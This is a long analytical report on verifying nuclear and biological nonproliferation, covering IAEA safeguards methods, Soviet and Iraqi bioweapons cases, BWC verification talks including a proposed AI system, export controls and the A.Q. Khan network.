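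Lee and colleagues, who work at South Korea's nuclear control institute, also point to a more important assumption in the method, which is that all the items in a group are alike and that the state has taken the same share from each falsified one. In practice, a container might be empty or only slightly short. Inspectors therefore divide the sample between quick checks, which reveal an empty container, and slower measurements, which can reveal a small shortfall.

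According to Lee and colleagues, the IAEA accepts a higher chance of a miss in states with more credibility and at less sensitive facilities. In the example of 200 containers, accepting a 50 per cent chance would reduce the number of checks needed from 42 to 14.

### What the 90 per cent figure means

A 90 per cent chance of detection, which means accepting a 10 per cent chance of a miss, is a design goal for sampling. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, describe the IAEA's measure as the probability of finding at least one defective item when there are enough of them to make up a significant quantity. Inspectors can sample only items that the state has declared. The goal is therefore much narrower than catching nine cheats in ten, which is how people often interpret the figure.

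A hidden enrichment plant with its own uranium supply adds nothing to N or D. Inspectors could check every declared container in the country and reach 100 per cent without improving their chance of finding the plant. Even for declared material, the agency calculates the figure in advance from the size of the sample. Nobody has compared it with a count of real diversions, and the known cases are too few for a useful comparison.

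Good accounting of nuclear material still makes a secret programme harder. A state that can't safely take material from its declared stocks has to produce it somewhere else, which means another plant, more purchases, more staff and usually several more years. Each of these makes intelligence agencies more likely to notice. The risk of detection may also deter some governments, although the IAEA describes the level of deterrence as "essentially non-quantifiable".

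### The Additional Protocol

Before the 1990s, inspectors on routine visits could go only to agreed points inside declared plants. The IAEA could request a special inspection elsewhere, but North Korea refused one in 1993.

After the discoveries in Iraq, the agency wanted to check that a state's declaration was complete as well as correct. In 1993 it started a reform called Programme 93+2. Some measures, such as taking dust samples in places inspectors already visited, needed no new legal powers. Others required the consent of each state, and in 1997 these became the Model Additional Protocol.

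A state that accepts the protocol has to tell the IAEA about its nuclear material and also about its uranium mines, its research on making and processing nuclear fuel, the buildings on its nuclear sites, and its manufacture and export of certain specialised equipment. Analysts can then look for inconsistencies, such as a company that makes centrifuge parts in a country with no declared enrichment plant.

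The protocol also gives inspectors "complementary access" to places they don't routinely inspect. They give 24 hours' notice, and sometimes as little as two, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*. Inspectors can visit any building on a declared nuclear site, as well as mines, closed plants and other places the state has reported. They can also ask to take samples at any other location. If the state can't let them in, it must make every reasonable effort to meet their request in another way, for instance by giving them access to a neighbouring location.

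These powers are much narrower than a right to search anywhere. The state can limit what inspectors see in order to protect commercial or military secrets, and they need a reason to choose one building over another. Inspectors also use the powers sparingly. In 2018, 183 of the agency's 3,011 field visits, or 6 per cent, were for complementary access, up from 140 the year before.

### Looking at the whole country

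Inspectors' findings go to a team in Vienna that evaluates everything the IAEA knows about one state. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), the team first lists every technically plausible route to a significant quantity of nuclear material. A route might start with spent fuel from a declared reactor and end in a hidden plant, or it might be secret throughout.

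The team then estimates how long each route would take. To make these estimates comparable between countries, experts from member states helped the agency define a model hidden plant with standard processing times. Routes that would take two years or less count as near term, two to five years as medium term, and more than five years as long term. Shorter routes and more sensitive materials get more frequent and thorough checks. The team sets a detection target for each step and chooses the inspections and analysis needed to meet it.

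Inspectors look for hidden steps through complementary access and through work at headquarters, where analysts compare state reports, satellite images, trade data and scientific papers. The analysts don't consider whether a government wants a bomb. This means an international body doesn't have to accuse members on the basis of their politics, but it also leaves out the question that American intelligence estimates concentrated on.

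By mid-2025 the IAEA had applied the latest version of this method to 45 states, and in almost all of them the number of expected field visits had stayed the same or fallen. It had already found no sign of undeclared work in any of the 45. It was still adapting the method for the rest, including those without an Additional Protocol, so the less worrying countries got the newest planning tools first. The IAEA reports that the results are consistent and reproducible, which is good evidence that different teams would treat similar states alike. But nobody has tested whether the resulting plans would uncover a hidden plant.

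### Swipe samples

Nuclear work scatters particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across, which settle on walls, floors and equipment. Inspectors pick them up by wiping surfaces with very clean cotton cloths. They work in pairs to avoid contaminating the samples, with one person handling the cloth while the other assists. They can also swipe their own hands and clothing first to check for particles they brought with them.

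A laboratory screens each cloth for radioactivity and for elements such as uranium and plutonium. It can then dissolve the whole sample to find its average composition, or examine single particles. Examining single particles often reveals more, because a few specks of highly enriched uranium would barely change the average for a cloth covered in natural uranium. Mass spectrometers, instruments that sort atoms by weight, measure how enriched each particle is. The agency compares the results with what the state says it has done at the site.

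Particles collected at an enrichment plant can reveal undeclared enrichment levels, but they may not show whether anyone intended them. In January 2023, inspectors found uranium particles enriched to 83.7 per cent at Iran's Fordow plant, where Iran had declared enrichment to no more than 60 per cent. Iran attributed them to unintended fluctuations in the process, and the IAEA later said that its information was not inconsistent with this explanation.

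Swipe sampling also requires someone to have found the right building. In 2008, the year after Israel bombed the reactor at al-Kibar, inspectors found processed uranium at the site during the only visit Syria allowed. The IAEA took until 2011 to conclude that the building was very likely a reactor. Sampling helped confirm a suspicion that came from Israeli intelligence.

### Satellite images

Satellites let the IAEA watch places its inspectors cannot enter. The agency bought 1,768 commercial images in 2023, according to its summary for that year, and more than 2,800 in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Purchases rose by almost 60 per cent in those two years, while the number of field visits fell slightly.

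A series of photographs taken over months can show an excavation, a new power line, a water pipe or a security fence, though a single photograph is seldom conclusive. Analysts can also compare the buildings on a nuclear site with those the state has listed. Images also help inspectors decide where to ask for access.

North Korea expelled IAEA inspectors in 2009, and since then the agency has relied heavily on satellites to follow the country's nuclear sites. Steam, vehicles and warm-water discharges indicate whether a reactor is running. Satellite images of an enrichment plant show the building and its cooling equipment, but not how much uranium it produces or how enriched that uranium is. The agency also has to know which building to watch. The enrichment plant that North Korea revealed in 2010 was at Yongbyon, one of the most closely photographed nuclear sites in the world.

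### Sampling a whole region

If inspectors could detect traces of nuclear work in air, water or soil far from the source, they would not need to know in advance which building to check. The Additional Protocol provides for this method, called wide-area environmental sampling. But the IAEA may not seek access for it until its Board of Governors, the group of member states that oversees the agency, has approved the method and the procedures, and the agency has consulted the state concerned. The board has not given that approval.

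The closest precedent is Iraq in the 1990s, where inspectors regularly sampled the main rivers and lakes. After Iraq lost the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave these inspectors powers that the IAEA doesn't have in other countries.

Covering a large country would also be expensive, because it would take many collection points and steady laboratory work. Wind and rain dilute whatever a plant releases, and analysts must distinguish it from what lawful nuclear plants and old weapons tests have left behind. The method is less promising for modern enrichment plants, which release very little, than for plants that release a lot.

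### Why some routes are easier to see

Plutonium production can be detected at two stages. The first is the reactor, which gives off heat that satellites can detect and needs cooling towers or a supply of water. The second is the reprocessing plant, where the state separates the plutonium from the spent fuel. Spent fuel is so radioactive that workers handle it by remote control behind thick walls, and moving it takes heavy shielded containers. When the plant cuts up and dissolves the fuel, it releases krypton-85, a radioactive gas that is difficult to trap because it barely reacts with anything. Sensors can sometimes detect the gas well beyond the site.

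Centrifuge enrichment plants are hard to detect from a distance. Uranium that has never been in a reactor is only weakly radioactive, so the building needs no heavy shielding. The machines normally release very little uranium, and the plant is small enough to pass for an ordinary commercial building. Swipe samples work well once inspectors are inside, but finding the plant usually depends on information from suppliers, intercepted messages or people who know about it.

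An enrichment programme as a whole is easier to find than its main building because it needs uranium ore or concentrate, a chemical plant to prepare the uranium, and thousands of precisely made machine parts. The Additional Protocol's reports on mines, research and equipment help because they cover supporting activities that a satellite might miss.

Building the weapon remains the hardest stage to detect, partly because the work fits into small sites. Much of it also involves conventional explosives and electronics, with no nuclear material present. Safeguards agreements generally do not require states to report such work, and the IAEA has a weaker claim to visit the places where it happens.

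These differences affect p, the yearly chance of discovery. Satellites and air sampling are less likely to detect a state that makes its material with centrifuges than one that builds a reactor and a reprocessing plant. Iraq turned to enrichment after losing its reactor, and North Korea added enrichment to its plutonium programme. As a result, detection has had to rely more on access to sites, tracking purchases, and informants.

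### How much of the world safeguards cover

In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at more than 1,300 facilities and other locations, according to its own figures. In 2025 it made nearly 3,000 field verifications in 191 states, collected nearly 1,000 samples, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, Xinhua reported. The IAEA has few staff in the field for this much work. They spent 14,302 days on verification in 2023, an average of about 39 people a day.

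Almost every country has a safeguards agreement with the IAEA, but what the agency can conclude depends on the type of agreement. Its strongest finding is the "broader conclusion", that all nuclear material in a state has remained in peaceful activities. The agency can reach it only for a state with both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol. The agency must also have found no indication that the state diverted declared material, misused a declared plant, or had undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country.

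The IAEA reached this broader conclusion for 75 states for 2025, the same number as for 2024, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c): Safeguards Implementation Report for 2025* (2026). It was still evaluating whether it could do so for another 63 states that had both agreements. Madden (2026), in *Viewpoint*, put the number of states under safeguards at 192 in July 2026, so the broader conclusion covers about two in five of them.

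For most of the others, the IAEA can say only that the declared material it checked stayed in peaceful use. In mid-2025, 47 states with safeguards agreements had no Additional Protocol in force, among them Brazil, Egypt and Iran. Thirteen states with little or no nuclear material still had an older form of agreement that suspends most reporting and inspection, and the IAEA no longer draws conclusions about them. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, accept safeguards only on particular plants and materials. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states choose which of their facilities to offer for safeguards.

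A country can lack a broader conclusion without being accused of anything. Ukraine did not receive one for 2025 because conditions outside its control kept inspectors from checking some of its material, and the European Union noted that inspectors had found nothing there to cause concern. Iran's case was much more serious because the IAEA could not reach any conclusion about material previously declared at several plants, including highly enriched uranium.

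The IAEA reviews the broader conclusion every year. The United Arab Emirates received it for the fourth year running (Rasheed, 2026, *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?*). A state that has it can qualify for "integrated safeguards", which allow fewer checks at some plants because the IAEA has looked for hidden work and found no sign of it. This frees inspectors for places that need them more. But if the IAEA is wrong about a state, it will also be checking that state's declared plants less often.

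## Why are secret biological programmes harder to find?

A secret biological programme can use ordinary laboratories and equipment that drug makers also buy, and it needs to keep only a small stock of microbes because it can grow more. By contrast, a state that wants more plutonium or fuel assemblies has to build a distinctive plant, and nuclear inspectors can weigh the plutonium and count the assemblies. No international body routinely inspects for biological weapons work.

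### The traces of a biological programme

Smithson's *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* compares the Soviet and Iraqi programmes, drawing on visits to 16 Soviet sites and interviews with more than 100 Soviet weapons scientists and dozens of UN inspectors. Much of the difficulty in finding secret biological programmes comes from the equipment they use. Factories use fermenters to make medicines, dairy products, alcohol and biofuel, and a weapons programme can use the same machines.

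The buildings look ordinary too. The Soviet Union had one of its largest bioweapons factories at Stepnogorsk, in what is now Kazakhstan. Satellite analysts could pick out the bunkers, but the other buildings had no outward sign of weapons production. Analysts also look for heavy security and large air-handling systems, but a medical laboratory that studies dangerous microbes may need both.

Inspectors can't account for biological agents the way they account for plutonium, because microbes multiply. A state can destroy almost all of its stock of an agent, keep a few vials and grow more later, so inspectors learn little from measuring the stock.

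Biological programmes can also be cheap enough to hide in a larger budget. *Pathogens as Weapons* (Koblentz, 2004) cites a US estimate that a simple plant able to make biological agents would cost $10 million, compared with hundreds of millions for one that makes fissile material. In 1999 a Pentagon agency spent $1.6 million building a small plant that could make biological agents.

Proliferators have more reason to keep quiet about biological weapons than about nuclear ones. A nuclear state eventually gains from revealing its bomb, because the bomb deters enemies. North Korea, for example, chose to show its enrichment plant to a visitor. Koblentz argues that biological weapons deter poorly and depend on surprise, since a government with accurate intelligence about them can prepare its medical services.

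Biological programmes do leave traces. Almost all of them have innocent explanations.

| Trace | Innocent explanation | Where it mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Guards, fences and large air-handling systems | Research on dangerous microbes | Iraq, 1991 |
| An unusual outbreak of disease | Natural infection, or an accident in lawful research | Sverdlovsk, 1979 |
| An isolated test range | Defensive trials or other military work | An island in the Aral Sea |
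| Bulk orders of laboratory supplies | Hospitals and vaccine makers | Iraq, 1995 |
| Scientists who stop publishing | Lost funding or commercial secrecy | Russia since the 1990s |

### The Soviet programme

Western governments did not grasp the size of the Soviet programme until a senior scientist defected in October 1989. By Smithson's account, it employed about 65,000 people at 40 to 50 facilities. Roughly 30,000 of them worked for Biopreparat, a civilian front that the government created in 1973, a year after signing the BWC. Many Biopreparat plants also made real medicines and veterinary products.

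American analysts had seen parts of the programme decades earlier. German intelligence files pointed to a biological test site on Vozrozhdeniye, an island in the Aral Sea, and aerial photographs from 1957 showed a guarded military installation there. In 1965 the analysts still declined to call it a biological test site because it didn't look like one that Americans would have built. Its test grids were small and unlike American ones, it had no sophisticated airstrip, and people lived on another island three miles away. By 1986 a US military intelligence booklet listed it as a "candidate" site.

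The best clue came from an accident in the spring of 1979, when an outbreak of anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected a leak from a military laboratory, because soldiers had arrived in force, aircraft had sprayed decontaminants, and the official figures on the disease were inconsistent. Some Western scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found the meat story plausible. After the Soviet collapse Meselson led a team to the city, and in 1994 it reported that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. A government can't easily hide an outbreak of that size, but outsiders still took 15 years to settle its cause.

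More recent accidents are just as hard to interpret. The Atlantic Council's *Five things to know about the death at Russia’s anti-plague laboratory* (2026) describes conflicting official accounts of an employee's death at a Russian plague research institute. Research on plague is lawful, so the death is not evidence of a weapons programme, but the conflicting accounts make it harder for outsiders to rule one out.

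By the 1980s US intelligence had linked at least seven military sites to the Soviet programme. Analysts had also concluded from Soviet scientific papers and other sources that the programme's scientists were trying to alter microbes genetically. They were right, but many officials didn't believe them. Doug MacEachin, the CIA's chief of arms control, said that the estimates "went beyond the evidence too many times". British and American officials also assumed that a country with nuclear weapons would not bother with biological ones. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Leningrad institute, disproved this when he defected to Britain in 1989.

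The Soviet programme employed enough people to fill a town, but until then nobody at a high level had defected. Many of the scientists lived in closed cities, where the KGB watched them constantly, and only a handful travelled abroad. Managers told many of them that their work was defensive, and few knew about everything their own institute did. Fewer people could therefore expose a programme than its size suggests.

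A smaller programme offers even fewer chances of a defection. The modern Soviet programme began in 1971. If its workforce averaged half of 65,000 over the next 18 years, it produced one high-level defector in about 585,000 person-years of work. At that rate, a programme with 500 staff would produce one about every 1,200 years. This calculation is crude, and the Soviet Union was an unusually closed country. Iraq's programme had about 500 staff, and its chief defected within 12 years. Defection rates vary a great deal between countries, which is a reason not to rely on defectors.

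Defectors also need questioners who understand what they are describing. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, reached the United States in 1992, and an American scientist who questioned him dismissed his account of engineered microbes as "sheer fantasy". Serguei Popov, another Soviet scientist, waited eight years for US intelligence officials to question him, and they asked little about his past work. Some of the scepticism may have been justified. The CIA and the Pentagon concluded that Alibek had exaggerated how much agent the Soviet Union made or could make. Western visitors later found enormous production capacity at the plants, which supports his claims about capacity but doesn't establish how much agent the plants produced.

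Moscow responded to Pasechnik's revelations by inviting British and American experts to sites it had carefully cleaned. They visited seven between 1991 and 1994. Staff had memorised cover stories and hidden what they could move, but the visitors still saw test chambers, hardened buildings and safety equipment out of proportion to the work their hosts described. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet Union had violated the treaty, and promised to close the programme. Russia has never let outsiders into the defence ministry's core biological sites. Smithson faults Britain and the United States for not pressing hard enough to get the programme closed.

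### Iraq

Iraq's biological programme had less than a hundredth of the staff of the Soviet programme. Israeli and American agencies began warning about it in the late 1980s, but they knew little about where the work took place. Coalition planners wanted the 1991 air campaign to destroy every biological site they knew of, so the list of targets shows how few sites had been identified.

| Site | What analysts thought before the war | What turned out to be true |
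|---|---|---|
| Salman Pak | Biological weapons site | Broadly correct |
| Al Taji | Biological weapons site | Broadly correct |
| Al Hakam | Not identified as a weapons site | Dedicated production plant, left undamaged |
| Al Daura | Civilian plant | Also made biological agent, left undamaged |
| Al Muthanna | Chemical weapons site | Also did biological research, testing and filling |
| Al Kindi | Made biological agents | Wrong |
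| Al Latifayah | Made biological agents | Wrong |
| Abu Ghraib | Suspected weapons site | Baby milk factory |

Five of these eight sites belonged to the programme, and analysts had recognised two of them. The other three, which analysts had also suspected, had no part in it. Aircraft also hit 19 storage bunkers, but not the places where Iraq had put its filled bombs and warheads. Analysts' most surprising miss was Al Hakam, which stood alone in the desert behind heavy security and had a layout like that of Iraq's main chemical weapons plant.

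After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and eliminate Iraq's banned non-nuclear weapons. In 1991 Iraq secretly destroyed its biological weapons, gave its Al Hakam plant a civilian cover story and made scientists sign a document accepting execution if they talked. Some inspectors suspected from their first biological inspection that Iraq was lying, but proving it took four years.

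The proof of Iraq's biological weapons programme came largely from its purchases. In 1988 a British company sold Iraq about 40 tons of growth media, the nutrients in which laboratories grow bacteria, supposedly for the health ministry. Hospitals use growth media to diagnose infections, but Iraqi hospitals needed at most about 200 kilograms a year. The order would have lasted them roughly 200 years, and growth media spoils long before that. When UNSCOM asked where it had gone, Iraq couldn't account for about 17 tons and blamed some of the loss on riots in 1991.

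On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had made biological agents, but denied having put them into weapons. Five weeks later Hussein Kamal, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of the programme, defected to Jordan. Iraq then admitted filling bombs and missile warheads with these agents, and handed over a large collection of documents. Inspectors had already forced Iraq to admit that the programme existed before Kamal's defection brought out its full extent, though popular accounts sometimes credit him with exposing it.

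Purchasing records were useful in Iraq because the country had bought so much abroad. They would have been far less useful against the Soviet Union, which relied mainly on domestic supplies. Iraq also began to replace imports. After it had trouble importing growth media in 1990, it learned to make its own from local ingredients, so a later programme might have left no foreign orders for growth media.

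Inspectors also had to follow up the import figures. An analyst abroad could have noticed that 40 tons was a strange amount for a health ministry, but UNSCOM could visit the sites, demand records and reject an answer that made no sense. Its inspectors also helped American photo analysts, who at first objected when findings on the ground contradicted their interpretations. UNSCOM's chief, Rolf Ekeus, arranged for inspectors and analysts to study the pictures together, and the analysts' interpretations improved.

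### Errors in both directions

Western agencies missed much of Iraq's biological programme before 1991 and later described one that no longer existed. In 2002 American analysts expressed "high confidence" that the programme was active, larger and more advanced than before the 1991 Gulf War. A British government dossier claimed, based on a single uncorroborated source, that Iraq could use some chemical or biological weapons within 45 minutes of an order. After the 2003 invasion, American searchers found no active biological programme.

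Koblentz argues that states tend to misjudge their rivals' biological weapons capabilities and intentions. The underlying cause is secrecy, which hides real programmes and also stops an innocent state from proving that it has none. Of the 44 suspected countries Carus counted, 18 probably never had a programme.

Mistaken suspicions can lead states to start real programmes. Soviet managers told their scientists that they were defending the country against an aggressive American programme, years after President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969. Iraq believed that Israel had been working on biological weapons since 1948, and wanted its own partly as a deterrent. A false positive may therefore increase the number of states that try to build biological weapons, as well as wasting inspectors' time.

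### Can anyone verify the treaty?

Many governments have concluded that nobody can verify compliance with the BWC. But Smithson argues that UNSCOM disproved the conventional wisdom that biological inspections can't work.

UNSCOM's findings refute the strongest version of the pessimists' view. Its inspectors exposed a small programme that had already destroyed its weapons and was hidden behind civilian plants. The visits to Soviet and Russian sites also support Smithson, since experts with much weaker powers than UNSCOM's saw through the cover stories even at sites their hosts had prepared for them.

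But the inspectors in Iraq and Russia already had good reason to suspect their hosts. UNSCOM also had sweeping powers under the ceasefire terms, photographs from American spy planes and years to work, and sanctions gave Iraq a reason to cooperate. No government would accept such terms voluntarily. The Russian visits are closer to what a treaty might provide, and when they ended, the most important military sites were still closed to inspectors.

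Routine inspections would produce more false alarms than correct ones, because most of the sites visited would be innocent. Suppose a country has 1,000 laboratories and factories with suitable equipment, of which five belong to a secret programme. If a visit raised an alarm at 80 per cent of the weapons sites and 5 per cent of the others, inspectors who visited every site would get four correct alarms and about 50 false ones. They would then need the time and authority to investigate them all.

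Supporters of inspection reasonably reply that nuclear safeguards can't guarantee to find a hidden plant either. Safeguards make cheating slower and riskier, and biological inspections might do the same by forcing a proliferator to maintain a cover story or build a separate site. The effect would probably be weaker, though. Al Hakam's chief technician claimed that its civilian production line could have switched to making a biological agent within a week.

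Smithson's case is convincing for a country that is already under suspicion and has to let inspectors in. The evidence that a treaty could give early warning about a country nobody suspects is much weaker.

### Twenty-five years of negotiation

Governments came closest to an inspection system in 2001. After more than six years of talks, they had a draft protocol that would have required members to declare their most relevant laboratories and plants. A new international organisation would have visited some of them, and a member could have asked it to investigate a suspected violation.

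The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. American officials argued that the inspections would be too weak to catch a determined cheat but intrusive enough to expose biodefence work and trade secrets. Supporters thought that declarations and visits would make cheating harder and give members a way to resolve doubts, though they had never expected certainty. The talks collapsed, and members didn't agree to take up verification again until 2022, when they created a working group on strengthening the convention.

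Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have depended on voluntary annual reports about their laboratories, vaccine plants and disease outbreaks. In 2025, 113 members submitted one, according to Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?*, and 74 of those restricted theirs. That left 39 public reports from 189 members, or about one in five. Other member governments can read the restricted reports, but nobody is responsible for checking whether any of them are true.

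The working group covers seven subjects, including verification, scientific advances and peaceful cooperation. Draft reports at its seventh session, in December 2025, recommended creating another group, on compliance and verification. At the ninth session, in August 2026, members made progress on a proposed body to review new science, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). They still disagreed about controls on transfers, as some wanted easier access to biological materials and technology while others defended their right to refuse exports. The group had five negotiating days left to finish a report for the treaty's review conference in 2027.

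Their last scheduled session was under way in Geneva on 7 December 2026, when UN Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates that the treaty still provides no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). Even a successful session would only send recommendations to the review conference, where a single government can block an agreement because members decide by consensus.

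### The countries under suspicion

Because there is no inspectorate, the most prominent public accusations come from the US State Department's annual compliance report. In the April 2025 edition, the department concluded that North Korea has a "dedicated, national-level offensive" programme, as quoted in Radio Free Asia's *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program* (2025). The department says North Korea has had a biological weapons capability since at least the 1960s.

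The department also lists Russia as having an offensive programme. According to Smithson, it concluded that Russia is "extensively modernizing" sites inherited from the Soviet programme. These sites include Sergiev Posad-6, a military institute near Moscow that once worked on viruses for weapons. Satellite images show construction there but not what it is for, and Russia describes its work as defensive.

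The findings on Iran and China are less definite. The department reported concerns about Iranian research and about Chinese military work on microbes and toxins. It said the Chinese work had continued in 2024 with the help of AI (The Washington Times, 2025). Such research can also be defensive. The department again complained about what China has failed to disclose.

These findings deserve some weight because the department can draw on intelligence that outsiders never see, but this also means outsiders can't check them. The United States was wrong about Iraq's weapons in 2003, so other governments have good grounds for wanting more than an American assurance.

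### An AI verification system

In September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would take the lead in enforcing the BWC, and promised an AI verification system that "everyone can trust". The US government gave few details of how the system would work. More than 14 months later, when Guterres spoke in Geneva, the treaty still had no verification system of any kind.

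The article in Georgetown Security Studies Review describes what such a system could do within the existing treaty. The system would start with the annual reports, which arrive in several languages and formats, and compare them with laws, budgets, purchasing notices, scientific papers, patents and public health records. It could flag a sudden change in a country's purchases, or a laboratory that stopped publishing in a field where it had been active. A human analyst would then review the flag, and a government could use it to ask questions through the consultations the treaty allows.

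Popov noticed that former colleagues in Russia had begun to publish only a few "lousy, lousy papers", and took this as a sign that the old secrecy was back. A computer could search for that pattern across thousands of laboratories, which no team of analysts could do by hand, but it would still have to distinguish secrecy from innocent causes such as a lost grant.

The Soviet and Iraqi cases suggest that better analysis alone would have achieved little. In the 1980s American analysts drew the right conclusion from Soviet scientific papers, but officials doubted them. A computer that reached the same conclusion might not have persuaded anyone either, at least until Pasechnik arrived. In Iraq, comparing a company's sales records with the country's hospital figures took only simple division, which needed no AI. The hard part was getting the records and figures, and then making Iraq explain the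 difference. AI could have helped find the sale if it had been one line among millions in a customs database that inspectors were allowed to search.

Access to data would also be uneven. A system that used only public information would produce the most information about open countries that publish a great deal, and little about North Korea. It could raise more questions about Germany than about Russia. Members could reduce the problem by giving the system their restricted reports, but these would contain only what governments had chosen to include. A proliferator could also plant false information.

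The members would also have to agree on rules. Few governments would accept a finding from a model whose reasoning they can't examine, or trust a system that an American company or agency controls. The article proposes that when the system flags a government's activities, that government should receive the reasons and have time to reply in writing. This would be fairer, but it would not give inspectors access to a building if the reply was unconvincing. Smithson similarly concludes that even a useful AI system would have to be accompanied by inspections.

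The article recommends starting with a voluntary one-year trial, limited to the annual reports and public information. The organisers would judge it by whether reports became more complete, how many countries took part, how many questions governments asked and resolved, and whether participants found the process fair. None of these measures would show whether the system can find a hidden programme.

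## How well do export controls and seizures work?

Most of the secret programmes described so far bought something important abroad. Export controls let governments refuse such sales and ask who is really buying. Seizures give them another chance to stop the goods after they have shipped.

### From list to licence

Export controls apply to a list of goods that governments define by their technical properties, so a machine tool above a certain precision needs a licence and a less precise one doesn't. To sell a listed item abroad, a company applies for a licence and names the buyer, the final user and the purpose. Officials compare these names with police and intelligence records. They often demand a certificate in which the final user promises not to resell the item or put it to military use. They can then approve the sale, refuse it or set conditions. Some governments also send officials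 after delivery to check that the item is at the location given in the certificate, but they need the importing country's permission.

No control list can include everything a weapons programme needs, because much of it is ordinary steel, pumps and electronics. A catch-all clause partly fills this gap by requiring a licence for an unlisted item if the exporter knows, or the government has warned it, that the item may end up in a nuclear, biological or chemical weapons programme. Officials who learn that a trading company is a front can then stop its order for ordinary valves. But the clause only helps if somebody knows about the buyer, and in court a prosecutor may have to prove what the exporter knew. Some major manufacturing economies also adopted catch-all clauses late. Taiwan planned to start enforcing one in January 2004, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies.

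Court records and UN reports describe the same few ways around these checks. A front company places the order for the programme, a false certificate names a harmless end user, or the goods travel through a country with weak controls.

### What the international rules can compel

A refusal achieves little if the buyer can get the same item next door, so governments have tried to coordinate their controls.

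| Arrangement | Who takes part | What it does | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group (1975) | 48 governments | Sets common lists of nuclear and dual-use goods, and conditions for selling them | Force a member to refuse a sale, or bind anyone outside |
| Australia Group (1985) | 42 countries and the European Union | Does the same for chemical and biological materials and equipment | The same |
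| Proliferation Security Initiative (2003) | More than 100 governments | Commits them politically to stop and search suspect cargo | Create a new right to board foreign ships |
| Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004) | Every UN member | Obliges states to outlaw the spread of these weapons to non-state groups, and to run effective border and export controls | Inspect a state's controls or punish weak ones |

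The Nuclear Suppliers Group formed after India's 1974 nuclear test, which relied on a reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The Australia Group formed in response to Iraq's chemical attacks on Iran, and began covering biological agents and equipment in the early 1990s. In both groups, each government makes its own licensing decisions. Members tell each other which sales they refuse, to keep buyers from getting the same goods from another member.

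Only Resolution 1540 is legally binding. States report on their laws to a UN committee, but a government can enforce a good law badly or take years to pass one. Malaysia, which had hosted a factory making centrifuge parts for Libya, did not pass a comprehensive export control law until 2010.

The Proliferation Security Initiative depends on consent. A ship on the high seas is subject to the laws of the country whose flag it flies, and other governments can normally board it only with that country's permission. The United States has signed agreements with Panama, Liberia and other countries with large shipping registries to get this permission faster.

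### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan ran Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme for about 25 years. In the 1970s he worked for a company connected with an enrichment plant in the Netherlands, and in 1976 he took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan. He built a network of foreign suppliers to equip Pakistan's plant, then used it to sell to other countries.

The first big sale took place in a Dubai hotel room in 1987, according to openDemocracy, when Iranian officials paid about $3 million for a set of designs. Iran struggled to buy the parts by itself, and from 1993 it also bought machines and components from the network, which became the foundation of the programme at Natanz. North Korea got about two dozen centrifuges around 2000, according to RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux?* (2023).

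Libya was the most ambitious customer. Its officials met Khan in 1984 but decided the technology was too demanding. After a smaller deal around 1990, they felt they had overpaid. In 1997 Libya received 20 complete centrifuges of an older type and components for another 200. In 2000 it ordered 5,000 of a newer type, and later raised the order to 10,000. RUSI estimates that a plant of that size needs about a million parts, many of which were made by a factory in Malaysia.

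The Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules did not stop this trade. The Wilson Center's *The Black Market in Nuclear Technology* describes how the network used papers naming false end users to send sensitive components to places with weak export laws, including Dubai, Malaysia and South Africa, and then secretly shipped them on. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), a report on Libya, lists 13 countries whose companies or other bodies made or shipped equipment for the order, including Germany, Italy, Japan and Switzerland, which are all members of the suppliers' group.

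British intelligence picked up occasional clues in the 1990s that Khan was discussing nuclear sales. By early 2000 it knew that he was at the centre of an international network, and in April analysts tentatively linked the network to Libya. Over the next three years they identified its base in Dubai, its production in Malaysia, and many of its people, banks and shipping companies. American and British agencies also had informants inside it. They put off closing the network to learn more about its customers.

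The delay allowed Libya to receive most of its important purchases after British intelligence had understood what the network was. According to the IAEA's chronology, the network supplied Libya with two sample centrifuges of the newer type and its first uranium gas in September 2000, and more gas in February 2001. A precision machine workshop followed in late 2001, and documents on nuclear weapon design by early 2002. Centrifuge components began to arrive in bulk in December 2002. A month later, British analysts were so worried about Libya's progress that the case for waiting had weakened.

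### The seizure of the BBC China

In September 2003 American and British intelligence learned that a ship with centrifuge parts for Libya would soon leave a Gulf port. The ship, a German-owned freighter called the BBC China, had loaded its cargo in Dubai. After it passed through the Suez Canal, German authorities contacted the owner, and the ship diverted to Taranto in southern Italy, where it arrived on 4 October. Officials gave the captain the numbers of five containers to unload, and these held thousands of centrifuge components. The cargo was not on the ship's manifest, and the ship had been less than two days from Libya, according to HeraldNet's *Parts interception may have forced Libya’s hand*.

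The seizure needed little from the Proliferation Security Initiative, which had published its principles only the month before. Germany, Italy and the shipowner all cooperated, and intelligence officers already knew which containers to open. American officials nevertheless said that the seizure demonstrated the initiative's value, according to DW's *German Ship Seized with Uranium-Making Parts for Libya*.

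Even with such good information, officials missed a container. It reached Libya in March 2004, and Libya reported it, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2004). The cargo they did stop was the fourth shipment from the Malaysian factory, and there is no public record that anyone stopped the first three.

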